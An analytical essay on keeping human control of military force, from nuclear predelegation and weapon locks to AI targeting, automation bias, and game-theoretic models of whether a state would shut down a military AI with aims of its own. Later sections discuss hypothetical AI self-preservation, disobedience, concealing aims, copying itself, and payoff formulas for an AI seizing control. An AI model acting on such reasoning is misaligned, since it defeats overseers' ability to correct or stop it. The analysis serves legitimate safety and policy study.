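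In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who ran the bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The instructions allowed a response to an attack that had begun, but LeMay was describing a first strike based on his own reading of Soviet intentions. This is a clear case of an agent whose aims differed from his principal's, and it involved the most destructive weapons in the world.

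Even so, later presidents kept the arrangement. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven commanders held launch authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Under a plan called Furtherance, the death or disappearance of the president could have led to a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan to allow a response against only one of the two countries and to limit the response to a conventional attack to conventional weapons. By 1976 the United States reportedly planned to revoke at least part of the predelegated authority. The public does not know whether any of it remains in force.

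Predelegation never led to an unauthorised launch, which counts in its favour. But the conditions for using it never arose, so nobody knows whether seven frightened commanders would have followed their instructions. The choice of weapons could also limit a president's options even if everyone obeyed him. During the Cuban missile crisis, senior Pentagon officials wanted to answer any bomber attack with conventional weapons only. The historian Christopher Bright found that they had not realised how completely the air defence plans depended on nuclear weapons.

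### Locks the services did not want

Presidents were giving authority away at the top while trying to tighten control further down. In 1960 inspectors visited NATO bases in Germany and Turkey and found allied aircraft on the runway carrying working American nuclear bombs, with foreign pilots in the cockpit. The only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot a pilot who tried to take off without permission. One of the inspectors, the physicist Harold Agnew, told him to shoot the bomb instead. The cryptographer Steven Bellovin quotes this account in a history of nuclear locks on a Columbia University web page.

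President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to the European allies until there was a plan to lock them. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962), he decided to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those with American units. The devices, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Early ones were little more than combination locks. Later versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock.

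Kennedy worried mainly that an ally might seize a weapon or that a disturbed soldier might fire one. During the missile crisis, American Jupiter missiles stood in Turkey without locks. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. This is a better precedent than the runaway drones because the missiles still worked and the United States was close to war, yet Kennedy was prepared to lose them to keep the decision for himself. He could still have retaliated without them, though, because the United States had thousands of other nuclear weapons.

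The services resisted the locks for years. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier, and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough. Engineers first called the devices "prescribed action links", then chose a name that sounded less restrictive, partly to placate the military. Bellovin thinks the services finally accepted the locks because they could spread locked weapons out in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, without giving the troops who held them the power to fire.

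Installation of the locks was slow. In 1974, when two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought each other, the US defence secretary learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no such locks. Some commanders in those countries wanted the weapons. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks.

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that before 1977 the unlock code for Minuteman missiles in US silos was eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. The military told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) stood by his claim and described the panel on which crews had to set the zeros before turning their keys. Blair had first-hand experience, and the Air Force had an obvious reason to deny his claim, but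 the public record doesn't settle the dispute.

If Blair was right, the code of eight zeros would be an extreme example of what Feaver calls the paradox of control, in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to get around them, sometimes without their superiors knowing. The zeros would have satisfied the rule that missiles must have a code while removing any risk that a crew might not receive it.

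Submarines went without the locks for decades. Nobody was likely to capture a submarine's missiles, and the Navy couldn't be sure of getting a code to a boat deep under water. It relied instead on procedures that involved several keys and most of the crew, and added a coded control system only later. This is a discouraging precedent for controlling undersea drones. The Navy could argue for exempting them because they would have the same communication problem, but they would have no crew to carry out such procedures.

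### The Soviet Union keeps a crew in the bunker

The Soviet Union came closer to automating its response to a surprise attack. By the late 1970s, Soviet leaders worried that missiles from American submarines could kill them within minutes. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the American journalist David Hoffman describes how designers considered a system that would have fired the country's missiles without any human decision once the leaders were dead. Instead, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985 and kept a small crew in the launch sequence.

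Much of the public description comes from Hoffman and from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear communications. They describe roughly these steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on, which gives permission in advance.
2. Sensors look for light, shock waves and radiation from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether its links to the military leadership still work. If they do, nothing further happens.
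4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers fire special rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining nuclear missiles.

Perimeter was therefore a form of predelegation in which machines judged whether the conditions had been met and people still gave the order. It is unclear how much choice those people had. They would have been cut off from everyone, with instruments showing that the country was under nuclear attack, and would have had little basis for refusing. Former Soviet officials also gave American interviewers differing accounts of how automatic the system was. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but outsiders can't check whether a crew still sits in the bunker.

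Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safety measure. A leader who received an uncertain warning of attack could switch it on and wait, knowing that his forces would retaliate even if he died. Without it, he might feel that he had to launch at once. This is a good argument as long as the sensors and communication links don't fail together while the system is on. The British survey experiments suggest that an automated threat may be more believable, but Perimeter added little to deterrence because Moscow kept it secret until after the Cold War.

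Feaver told the Senate that removing people from the launch sequence had been technically possible for decades, but that every generation of strategic leaders had considered it "foolhardy in the extreme". His account is slightly too reassuring, because Soviet designers worked on the idea. Still, as far as outsiders know, no nuclear state has fielded a fully automatic system, and the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is consistent with that record.

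### Machines that could not resist

Governments will clearly give up weapons to stay in command, even a Reaper drone that costs millions of dollars. Kennedy was ready to destroy missiles in the middle of a crisis. But governments would not accept the risk of being unable to strike back, and to avoid it Eisenhower gave generals the power to start a nuclear war. An AI system that ran a country's air defences would be much more like the nuclear forces than like a stray drone, because its owners would worry about what an enemy might do in the hours after they switched it off.

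The machines in all these cases were also easy opponents, because none could hide, resist or plan. Even so, the Hellcat survived 208 rockets while flying over southern California in plain view and taking no evasive action. A system with military objectives of its own might fly over cities to deter anyone from shooting it down, or send false position reports to hide that it had strayed. Operators knew they had lost control of the Hellcat, the Reaper and the Bayraktar because the aircraft stopped responding. They would get no such warning from a system that kept acknowledging orders while it pursued something else.

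Predelegation would also be riskier with such a system than it was with Eisenhower's commanders. Their authority lasted only while they could not reach the president, and a general could be fairly sure who was on the line. The runaway flotilla mistook a genuine recall for an enemy fake. If it had been allowed to fight only while out of contact, its permission would never have ended, even if the navy had sent the recall every hour, because it would have dismissed each one as fake.

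## Can control exist on paper and be missing in practice?

People can also lose control of armed forces even when every machine follows its instructions. An officer who approves targets proposed by software formally authorizes every strike, but she may have very little influence over what her brigade attacks. A state could lose control of its forces in this way without anyone deciding to give it up.

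### Thirty seconds for each target

Suppose a brigade headquarters has 20 analysts who find six targets an hour by hand (all numbers here are invented). The army then installs a decision-support system that proposes targets, and one officer must decide whether to approve each one. A full check takes her eight minutes. She watches the drone video, looks at what else is nearby and finds out how old the information is. One proposal in 20 is wrong, and a full check catches four out of five of those. When she has no time for a full check, she approves the target.

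| Targets an hour | Seconds for each | Share she can check fully | Wrong targets proposed an hour | Wrong targets she approves an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600 | 100% | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 120 | 25% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 120 | 30 | 6% | 6 | 5.7 |

The system does well at six targets an hour, so the commander, who wants to strike before the enemy moves, raises the rate to 120. The officer can still check only seven or eight an hour. The brigade hits about 20 times as many targets as before and makes 95 times as many mistakes, although a human still approves every target, as the rules require.

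She could refuse any target she hasn't checked. But the brigade would then be back to seven or eight targets an hour, and her commander would ask why the army had bought the system.

Israel has used software called Lavender in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants. Early reporting described operators spending only seconds on each strike, which is close to the bottom row of the table. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says this reporting was probably wrong. Citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, it says the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target Israeli commanders required under their rules of engagement. Israel says that officers approve the targets.

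If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important human decision came earlier, when commanders chose the threshold. Commanders who accept a system that is right nine times in ten accept that, at the highest rate in the table, it will send the approving officer 12 wrong targets an hour. This is still human control if the commanders know the true error rate and can tighten the threshold. If their figure comes from tests in different terrain, they can't check what they approved any more than the officer can.

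### Do people trust the screen too much?

The table assumes that the officer uses her eight minutes well whenever she has them, but automation bias may prevent that. It can lead people to act on a system's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission).

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training,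 and whether it was right.

People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Those with a moderate knowledge of AI followed it most readily. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, the chance of switching was 25 per cent for them, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short training course could therefore make an officer trust AI more than no training would.

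Switching isn't always a mistake, though. In the practice rounds, people averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested system. Only part of the reliance measured by the 23 per cent figure was over-reliance.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring over-reliance in May 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They counted only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the right answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the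 estimates are about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this is doubtful evidence that distrust of AI was the more common problem. The 516 cadet rounds in their count are about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets heard from an AI (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so the 45 per cent probably includes many rounds in which cadets had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

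The low rate of over-reliance among cadets is encouraging, but the survey took them about 12 minutes and the advice was wrong about half the time, while the officer in the brigade sees 19 good proposals for every bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more over-reliance errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Users may therefore scrutinize a better system less.

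The experiments also tested only errors of commission. Errors of omission may matter more to a government's control over a war. If the system stops proposing targets in one district, or never suggests a pause, the officer has no proposal to reject.

The best-known accidents of this kind happened in 2003, when Patriot air-defence missiles twice hit friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn, citing the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary among other sources, describe a cascade of human and machine failures: the systems for tracking aircraft and telling friend from enemy failed, an automated decision aid made an error, and established practice favoured the automated settings. That last cause was organisational, so testing each operator for automation bias might not have revealed it. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an army's procedures tell soldiers to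 trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedures.

Rejecting correct information from a machine can be just as deadly as trusting its mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. An army that responded to the Patriot accidents simply by telling crews to overrule the machine more often would risk repeating this error.

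### Fewer people who could do the work by hand

Two years later, the brigade has cut its analysts from 20 to three because the other 17 had little left to do. The officer's successor has never built a target from raw video, and even with ten minutes for a full check, he catches only two wrong proposals in five. Slowing the system back down to six proposals an hour would therefore no longer restore the old standard.

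There is little direct evidence that officers' skills decay in this way, but Horowitz and Kahn found that people who were worse at the task relied on the machine more. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on an AI's advice over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. If officers get less practice, they will probably rely on the system more, which would reduce their practice further.

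There is better evidence that AI lets a small staff do the work of a large one. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. This compares two different units many years apart, and it doesn't mean the Army dismissed 1,980 people. But if Maven failed during a war, those 20 people could not do the work of 2,000 by hand.

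Something similar may be happening to the reports Congress uses to oversee the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, as saying that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time. The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, and many of them probably deserve no more than five hours. But staff spent some of those 200 hours finding out what a programme was doing, and an official who only edits an AI draft may never find out.

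Staffs can also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. The Pentagon lost about 10 per cent of its civilian workforce in 2025 without consistently analysing the effect on readiness, according to *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026). An understaffed office has more reason to use the software and less time to check it.

### A plan that needs the machine

The brigade has planned its next offensive, including the ammunition deliveries and the timing of the advance, around finding 120 targets an hour. In the first month, a commander who distrusted the system could have switched it off and lost nothing, since 20 analysts would have gone back to finding six targets an hour. Now there are three analysts, who would find about one an hour. The commander still has a working switch and the authority to use it, but switching the system off would wreck the offensive.

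Armed forces depended in the same way on automatic gunsights in 1956 and on nuclear air-defence weapons by 1962. The Pentagon got six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that it now depends on AI too.

AI is now moving into planning as well. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, a 2025 essay from a Canadian peace research institute, describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft to provide AI-assisted planning and decision support. The essay warns that later systems could need people only for a final approval. A general choosing among three plans has much less of a choice if software wrote all three and nobody left on his staff can write another.

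Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that models which advise commanders may drift over time in ways their operators can't detect, and that too much trust makes failures harder to spot. The drift could happen without any malice. For example, a planning model might gradually favour targets that its sensors detect best, and the brigade would end up fighting where the data was good rather than where the government needed it.

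A government that depends on the system in this way can still end a war. The software in the brigade has no aims of its own, so if the cabinet orders a ceasefire, the officer stops approving targets and the strikes stop. But the government can no longer keep fighting without the system. That would matter most if it discovered halfway through a war that the system was pursuing a goal the government had never set, and an AI that deliberately concealed its aims would need to deceive only a few people.

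### What the auditors found at the Pentagon

On 14 October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon applies its own AI principles. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story on KJZZ, reports that the GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects. Some projects identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or support tactical decisions.

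Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said the project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's six responsible-AI tenets from a 2021 memo, which call for measures including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

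The first figure may be the most encouraging of the three, even though it sounds the most alarming, because a team has to look for risks before it can identify any. The other four teams may have had safe projects, or they may not have looked. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because tests run before deployment can't detect drift that happens afterwards.

The GAO's survey is good evidence that these gaps exist in some projects, but almost no evidence of how common they are. It covered only ten of more than 300 projects. If the GAO had drawn those ten at random, three "don't knows" would be consistent with anything from about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects. Even that range may not apply, because ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes the ten as selected use cases. The officials were also reporting on their own work. Some of the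 projects were at an early stage, when nobody might reasonably know who would monitor them later, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

The review's findings about oversight of this work don't depend on the sample. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April. A council meant to help different parts of the department apply the principles did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts said more collaboration could have eased problems they ran into during that time.

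For most of a year, the Pentagon had principles, a division and a council for responsible AI, but the council never met during that time. The principles were also not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they are in a memo, which is weaker than a department instruction.

The Pentagon accepted the GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the GAO published its report. The shortage may persist, though, because officials had told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts while their office was being reorganised.

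### Gradual disempowerment

The brigade's story is a small version of an argument about whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. Governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote, buy things and protest, but also, in the paper's view, because these institutions need human work to function. If machines do that work, people lose this less visible source of influence, and their votes, purchases and protests have less effect too.

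One of the main ways states depend on people is to staff their armed forces and police. A government that needs soldiers can't treat them or their families too badly, and soldiers can refuse orders. Automation weakens both restraints. But states that rely on people for defence fall behind those that hand more power to AI, so even a government that sees the danger has a reason to keep automating.

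Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no machine misbehaves. Each system may do exactly what its users ask while the institution as a whole drifts away from what people want. In an army, one system would find targets accurately, another would plan efficiently, and a third would check the first two because no human can keep up with them. The generals would still sign the orders and the cabinet would still meet, but what the systems were good at would determine how the war was fought.

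This is a persuasive account of incentives, and the brigade example shows that each step can look sensible when someone takes it. But it is not evidence that the steps add up to a permanent loss of control, because Kulveit and colleagues reason from history and economics and have no case of an army where that has happened. They are also discussing humanity's influence over the state, whereas a small group of leaders could keep firm command of an automated army after everyone else had lost any say in what it did.

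*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, argues that they share the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. War makes interruptions likely, because an enemy will jam the links, bomb the data centre and feed the sensors false information. An army that can't work without its software is vulnerable to these attacks, so commanders have a selfish reason to keep human skills alive. In 2015 the US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars, which it had dropped in the late 1990s, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS.

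### Do armed forces correct course?

Militaries do learn from their failures, which is the usual reply to arguments like Kulveit and colleagues'. This happens particularly when the failure is obvious and the victims are their own. The Patriot accidents killed allied or friendly aircrew, so there were wrecks to examine and governments that wanted an explanation. If the officer in the brigade approves a wrong target behind enemy lines, the system may record a successful strike. She could keep making 5.7 mistakes an hour for months without anyone on her own side finding out.

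Armed forces have also corrected slower failures before they caused a disaster. President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in NATO commands before anyone had stolen or misused one, and the responsible-AI council started meeting again without an accident to prompt it. But the poor guarding of the NATO weapons was discovered only because inspectors checked.

The cases therefore support the optimists on failures that people can see, but favour Kulveit and colleagues on failures that go unobserved. They don't show that the drift is irreversible. It should also be fairly easy to detect, at least in targeting. An inspector could slip known false targets into the officer's queue and count how many she rejects. She would reject about 80 per cent of the false targets at six proposals an hour, and about 5 per cent at 120 an hour. The brigade could also plan and fight an exercise once a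 year with the system switched off, to see how much its staff can still do without it.

Both tests need inspectors who don't answer to the commander who wants the higher rate, and enough of them to visit every unit that uses such a system. With a staff of three, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division would have about a hundred projects per person.

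## Would a state shut down its own military AI if it pursued aims of its own?

Suppose inspectors find that the AI running a country's air defences has moved interceptors away from two cities to guard its own data centres and ignored an order to move them back. People who think a human-controlled state would not tolerate such an AI expect the government to switch it off, even if doing so had considerable drawbacks.

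There is a strong case that a state would shut down a military AI that pursued aims of its own. Such a system would be an armed rival inside the state. Having helped to plan the army's movements, it could locate units and predict how they would respond. A government can offer mutinous soldiers a pardon or back pay, but it has much less to offer a machine and little reason to trust the machine's promises.

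But governments sometimes tolerate armed rivals. Lebanon's government coexisted for decades with Hezbollah, an armed movement that its army could hardly have disarmed without a civil war. Anyone who argues that a state would shut down a military AI with aims of its own therefore has to explain why the state would fight the AI rather than come to terms with it.

### Why a deal might not hold

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to this question. The model is a standard account of war that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Two sides divide something worth 1. If they fight, the winner gets everything except the share *d* that the fighting destroys. A side with a chance *p* of winning therefore expects *p*(1 − *d*) from a war. If the chances are even and fighting destroys a fifth of the total, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Both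 would do better to split the whole evenly without fighting, getting 0.5 each, so the model has to explain why wars happen at all.

In this model, sides fight when they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Goldstein expects both problems to be unusually bad between people and AI. He is writing about AI with roughly human-level power, since a much weaker system would pose little threat and people would have no hope of defeating a much stronger one.

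Disagreement about the odds is likely because nobody has fought such a war, and a score on a test of AI ability doesn't translate into a chance of victory. Goldstein also expects many people to be overconfident, assuming that a machine can never be more than a tool and that their own victory is certain.

Trust is difficult because the AI will probably grow stronger. More data and computing power make AI systems more capable, sometimes in sudden jumps, and the systems may help to improve themselves. An AI that accepts a bargain today can demand a better one next year. The side that is becoming relatively weaker therefore has a reason to strike first, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi reactor to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational opponents may still be able to reach a bargain during a gradual shift in power, so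 he worries most about sudden shifts.

### Fight today or bargain tomorrow

An example with invented numbers shows how this could lead a government to act. A government and its AI have something worth 1 to divide today and something else worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner takes both, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The government has a 0.8 chance of winning today, so its expected gain from fighting now is 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5.

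If the government waits, its chance of winning falls to 0.3. The AI could then expect 0.6 from a fight (0.7 × 1 − 0.1), so it would reject any bargain that gave it less. That leaves the government with at most 0.4 tomorrow. Even if the AI gives up everything today, peace is worth only 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 to the government, so it fights now.

| | Government | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fight today | 1.5 | 0.3 |
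| Peace, with the AI conceding everything today | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| A deal that both would prefer to fighting | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The last row shows why this is a commitment problem. The AI would be willing to promise the government 0.6 tomorrow, since the AI would still be better off than if it fought today. But the government knows in advance that by tomorrow the AI will be strong enough to insist on 0.6 for itself.

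With a 0.8 chance today, the government fights only if its chance tomorrow will be below 0.4. If the government could keep the AI from growing stronger, for instance by freezing its software and giving it no new weapons, it might not need to fight. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities for roughly this reason. But he points out that a deal over an AI's right to improve itself, or over an off switch, would shift power between the two sides. He compares this to the Golan Heights, high ground that gives an advantage to whichever army holds it. An AI that accepted an off switch would give up its ability to resist the government's later demands.

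In the example, a confident government could also make the opposite mistake. Ministers who believe they can switch the system off just as easily next year will put their chance of doing so then at 0.8 instead of 0.3. They will then value peace at up to 1.9 and decide to wait.

Taking back only some of the AI's control may not keep the conflict limited. Goldstein borrows Schelling's idea that enemies keep a war limited by stopping at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline, which each expects the other to respect. People and AI may not share any such boundaries. A ministry might want to take back one air-defence sector and leave the AI in charge of the rest, but the AI would have no particular reason to believe that the ministry would stop there.

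### Two bleaker models

In the two-period example, the government's choice depends on the numbers. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under present law, people and advanced AI would probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Both would be better off if neither attacked, but neither can rely on the other to hold back.

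The argument begins with the company's ownership of the AI system it made. A system whose goals overlap 40 per cent with its owner's is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap 80 per cent, so the owner wants to switch off or retrain even a partly misaligned system. The system has a reason to resist, because either step would stop it from achieving its goal, and its resistance gives the owner, and eventually the government, more reason to act. Threatening to punish the system would deter it very little, since it already expects its owner to turn it off.

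Salib and Goldstein think the way to avoid conflict is to give such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. People and AI could then make many small trades, until both had more to gain from continuing to trade than from fighting. A government might, for example, give its air-defence AI computing power for every missile it shot down.

A state that bought services one at a time from an AI with its own aims would be tolerating it, and in the middle of a war the deal might look fairly good. But the government most wants obedience, and an AI that sells its services this way can still refuse. Salib and Goldstein also accept that no court could enforce a promise by people and AI not to destroy each other, because a breach would leave nobody to sue.

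Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, tries to work out exactly when people would strike first. An AI earns a reward *r* in each period in which it keeps running. It values a reward one period away at a fraction γ of the same reward now. If it stays obedient, people shut it down in any given period with probability *p*. It can instead seize control for good, at a one-off cost *C*. The two choices are worth:

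- staying obedient: *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))
- seizing control: −*C* + γ*r* / (1 − γ)

With *r* = 1, γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, obedience is worth about 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 − *C*. The AI therefore fights unless *C*, the penalty it incurs by fighting, exceeds about 48.75, or nearly 49 periods' worth of reward. Saklakov concludes that peace is stable only if the AI would be worse off fighting than obeying, and that if it would gain or break even, people who know this will move to shut it down first.

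Saklakov's conclusion supports the claim that a state would act against such an AI, but only under the strong assumptions that there is one human authority, that each side knows the other's incentives, and that a takeover always succeeds. Saklakov acknowledges that checking an AI's incentives in advance may require too much computation, so a defence ministry is unlikely to know them. He also calls pre-emption the human's dominant strategy, although in his payoff table a human facing a cooperative machine does better by trusting it.

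Although he doesn't say so, his formulas also imply that the AI fights only because people might shut it down. If they never do, so that *p* = 0, obedience is worth 100 and seizing control is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI has no reason to fight. A government could try to remove that motive by promising never to shut the AI down, but it would be giving up command to avoid a fight, and the AI would have no reason to believe the promise.

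### How sure would the government have to be?

All these models assume that people know whether the AI is pursuing aims of its own. In practice, the inspectors might be wrong about why it moved the interceptors and didn't move them back. It could have moved them because it expected an attack on the data centres, and a faulty link could have prevented it from receiving the order to return them.

Suppose that shutting down a loyal system by mistake would leave the government 0.5 worse off. If the system is disloyal and concedes everything at stake today, shutting it down now gains the government only 0.1 (1.5 instead of 1.4). The government should then do so only if it is more than about 83 per cent sure that the system is disloyal. If a disloyal system would concede only half of what is at stake today, the government would get 0.9 from peace and gain 0.6 by shutting the system down, so it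 would need to be only about 45 per cent sure.

A military AI that has its own aims but does whatever its owners want for now behaves exactly like a loyal one. Its owners might therefore have the least reason to remove the system that would later be hardest to remove. They would probably disarm a clumsier system that disobeyed early.

Tests are of limited help in finding out whether a military AI is pursuing aims of its own. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) report in a RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, that advanced models have shown warning signs, including deception and attempts at self-preservation. They also note that detection relies mostly on tests before release and on companies' own monitoring, and that models may behave differently when they are being tested. These findings make a disloyal military system more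 plausible, but a government can't tell from them whether its own system is disloyal.

### What officials did in RAND's exercise

RAND has also put people in something like the minister's position. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Players took the roles of the US president's senior national security advisers. By the report's count, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had one official among its 12 players, while another consisted entirely of officials.

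In the first half, a cyberattack took over vehicles, drones, robots and utilities, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what their goals were.

In every run, the players wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected, and once they knew the cause, they wanted to attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. No group is reported to have argued for leaving the agents alone. This supports the view that officials would act, although the players had little reason to do otherwise, since the agents had killed Americans and were not defending anyone.

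Attribution mattered because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The players found some steps that made sense in either case, including protecting military command networks and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

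A government might not recognize that its military AI was pursuing aims of its own. If interceptors moved without orders, officers might blame an enemy hack because that is a more familiar explanation. They might then give the AI more freedom to defend itself.

### Who would give the order?

Saklakov assumes a single human authority, which is a poor description of a government. In the air-defence example, the general who runs the system has staked his career on it, the supplier insists that it is working properly, and the interior minister wants it shut down tonight. Saklakov mentions that some groups might want to keep such a system for their own advantage, but he leaves the case of several human groups to later work.

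The officials also have no agreed point at which they would have to stop arguing. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Delay makes the state less able to act and gives it less reason to. In the two-period example, if the officials argue until today's chance of success has fallen from 0.8 to 0.75, a fight is worth 1.4, the same as the best available peace.

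An automatic rule could settle some of these arguments before a crisis. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, for accidents in which no machine is working against its operators. For an AI that deliberately resists control, he prefers planned, escalating steps that officials authorise one by one, because an intelligent opponent will adapt to whatever they do. That seems right, but officials would need to know which kind of incident they faced, and his framework does not cover detection.

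### Would they do it during a war?

Suppose an enemy sends 50 long-range drones at a city every night. Five get through when the AI runs the defences, and 20 get through when crews run them by hand. If the government switches the AI off for two weeks, the city takes 210 extra hits. Ministers would be accepting that certain loss to avoid a danger their own experts disagreed about.

In the two-period example, if shutting the system down in wartime lowers the government's payoff by an extra 0.2, acting now yields 1.3 instead of 1.5. That is less than the 1.4 the government could get from a fully compliant AI, so it waits. It would still act against an AI that conceded only half of today's stake, because peace would then yield only 0.9.

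The extra harm depends partly on how the government prepared. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. If well-trained crews and spare radars cut the wartime harm from 0.2 to 0.05, acting is worth 1.45 and again beats the best peace. A state that has let its staff lose the ability to work without the machine will find a shutdown much harder to choose.

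Switching the system off for one quiet night might not be enough, either. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If officials lift containment before the threat is removed, the AI can operate freely again. An AI that expected a shutdown might also have left dormant copies of itself on other machines. A ministry could lose its best air defence for months while engineers searched for copies that might not exist.

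### Is there a switch that works?

The players in RAND's exercise wanted to shut down connected machines, but in every run they questioned whether the United States could do so on a large scale. Smith and colleagues report that the players wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, arrangements with the companies that build and run the machines, and a plan, and thought the country had none of these. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines, since an AI that had taken over the software might block an electronic command.

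A military AI that runs from a headquarters would be easier to shut down, because soldiers could enter the building and cut the power. In the two-period example, a government needs more than a 75 per cent chance of success to prefer fighting now. A battalion that knew the building's layout might well give it that chance, provided the system hadn't copied itself elsewhere and the weapons it commanded didn't keep firing.

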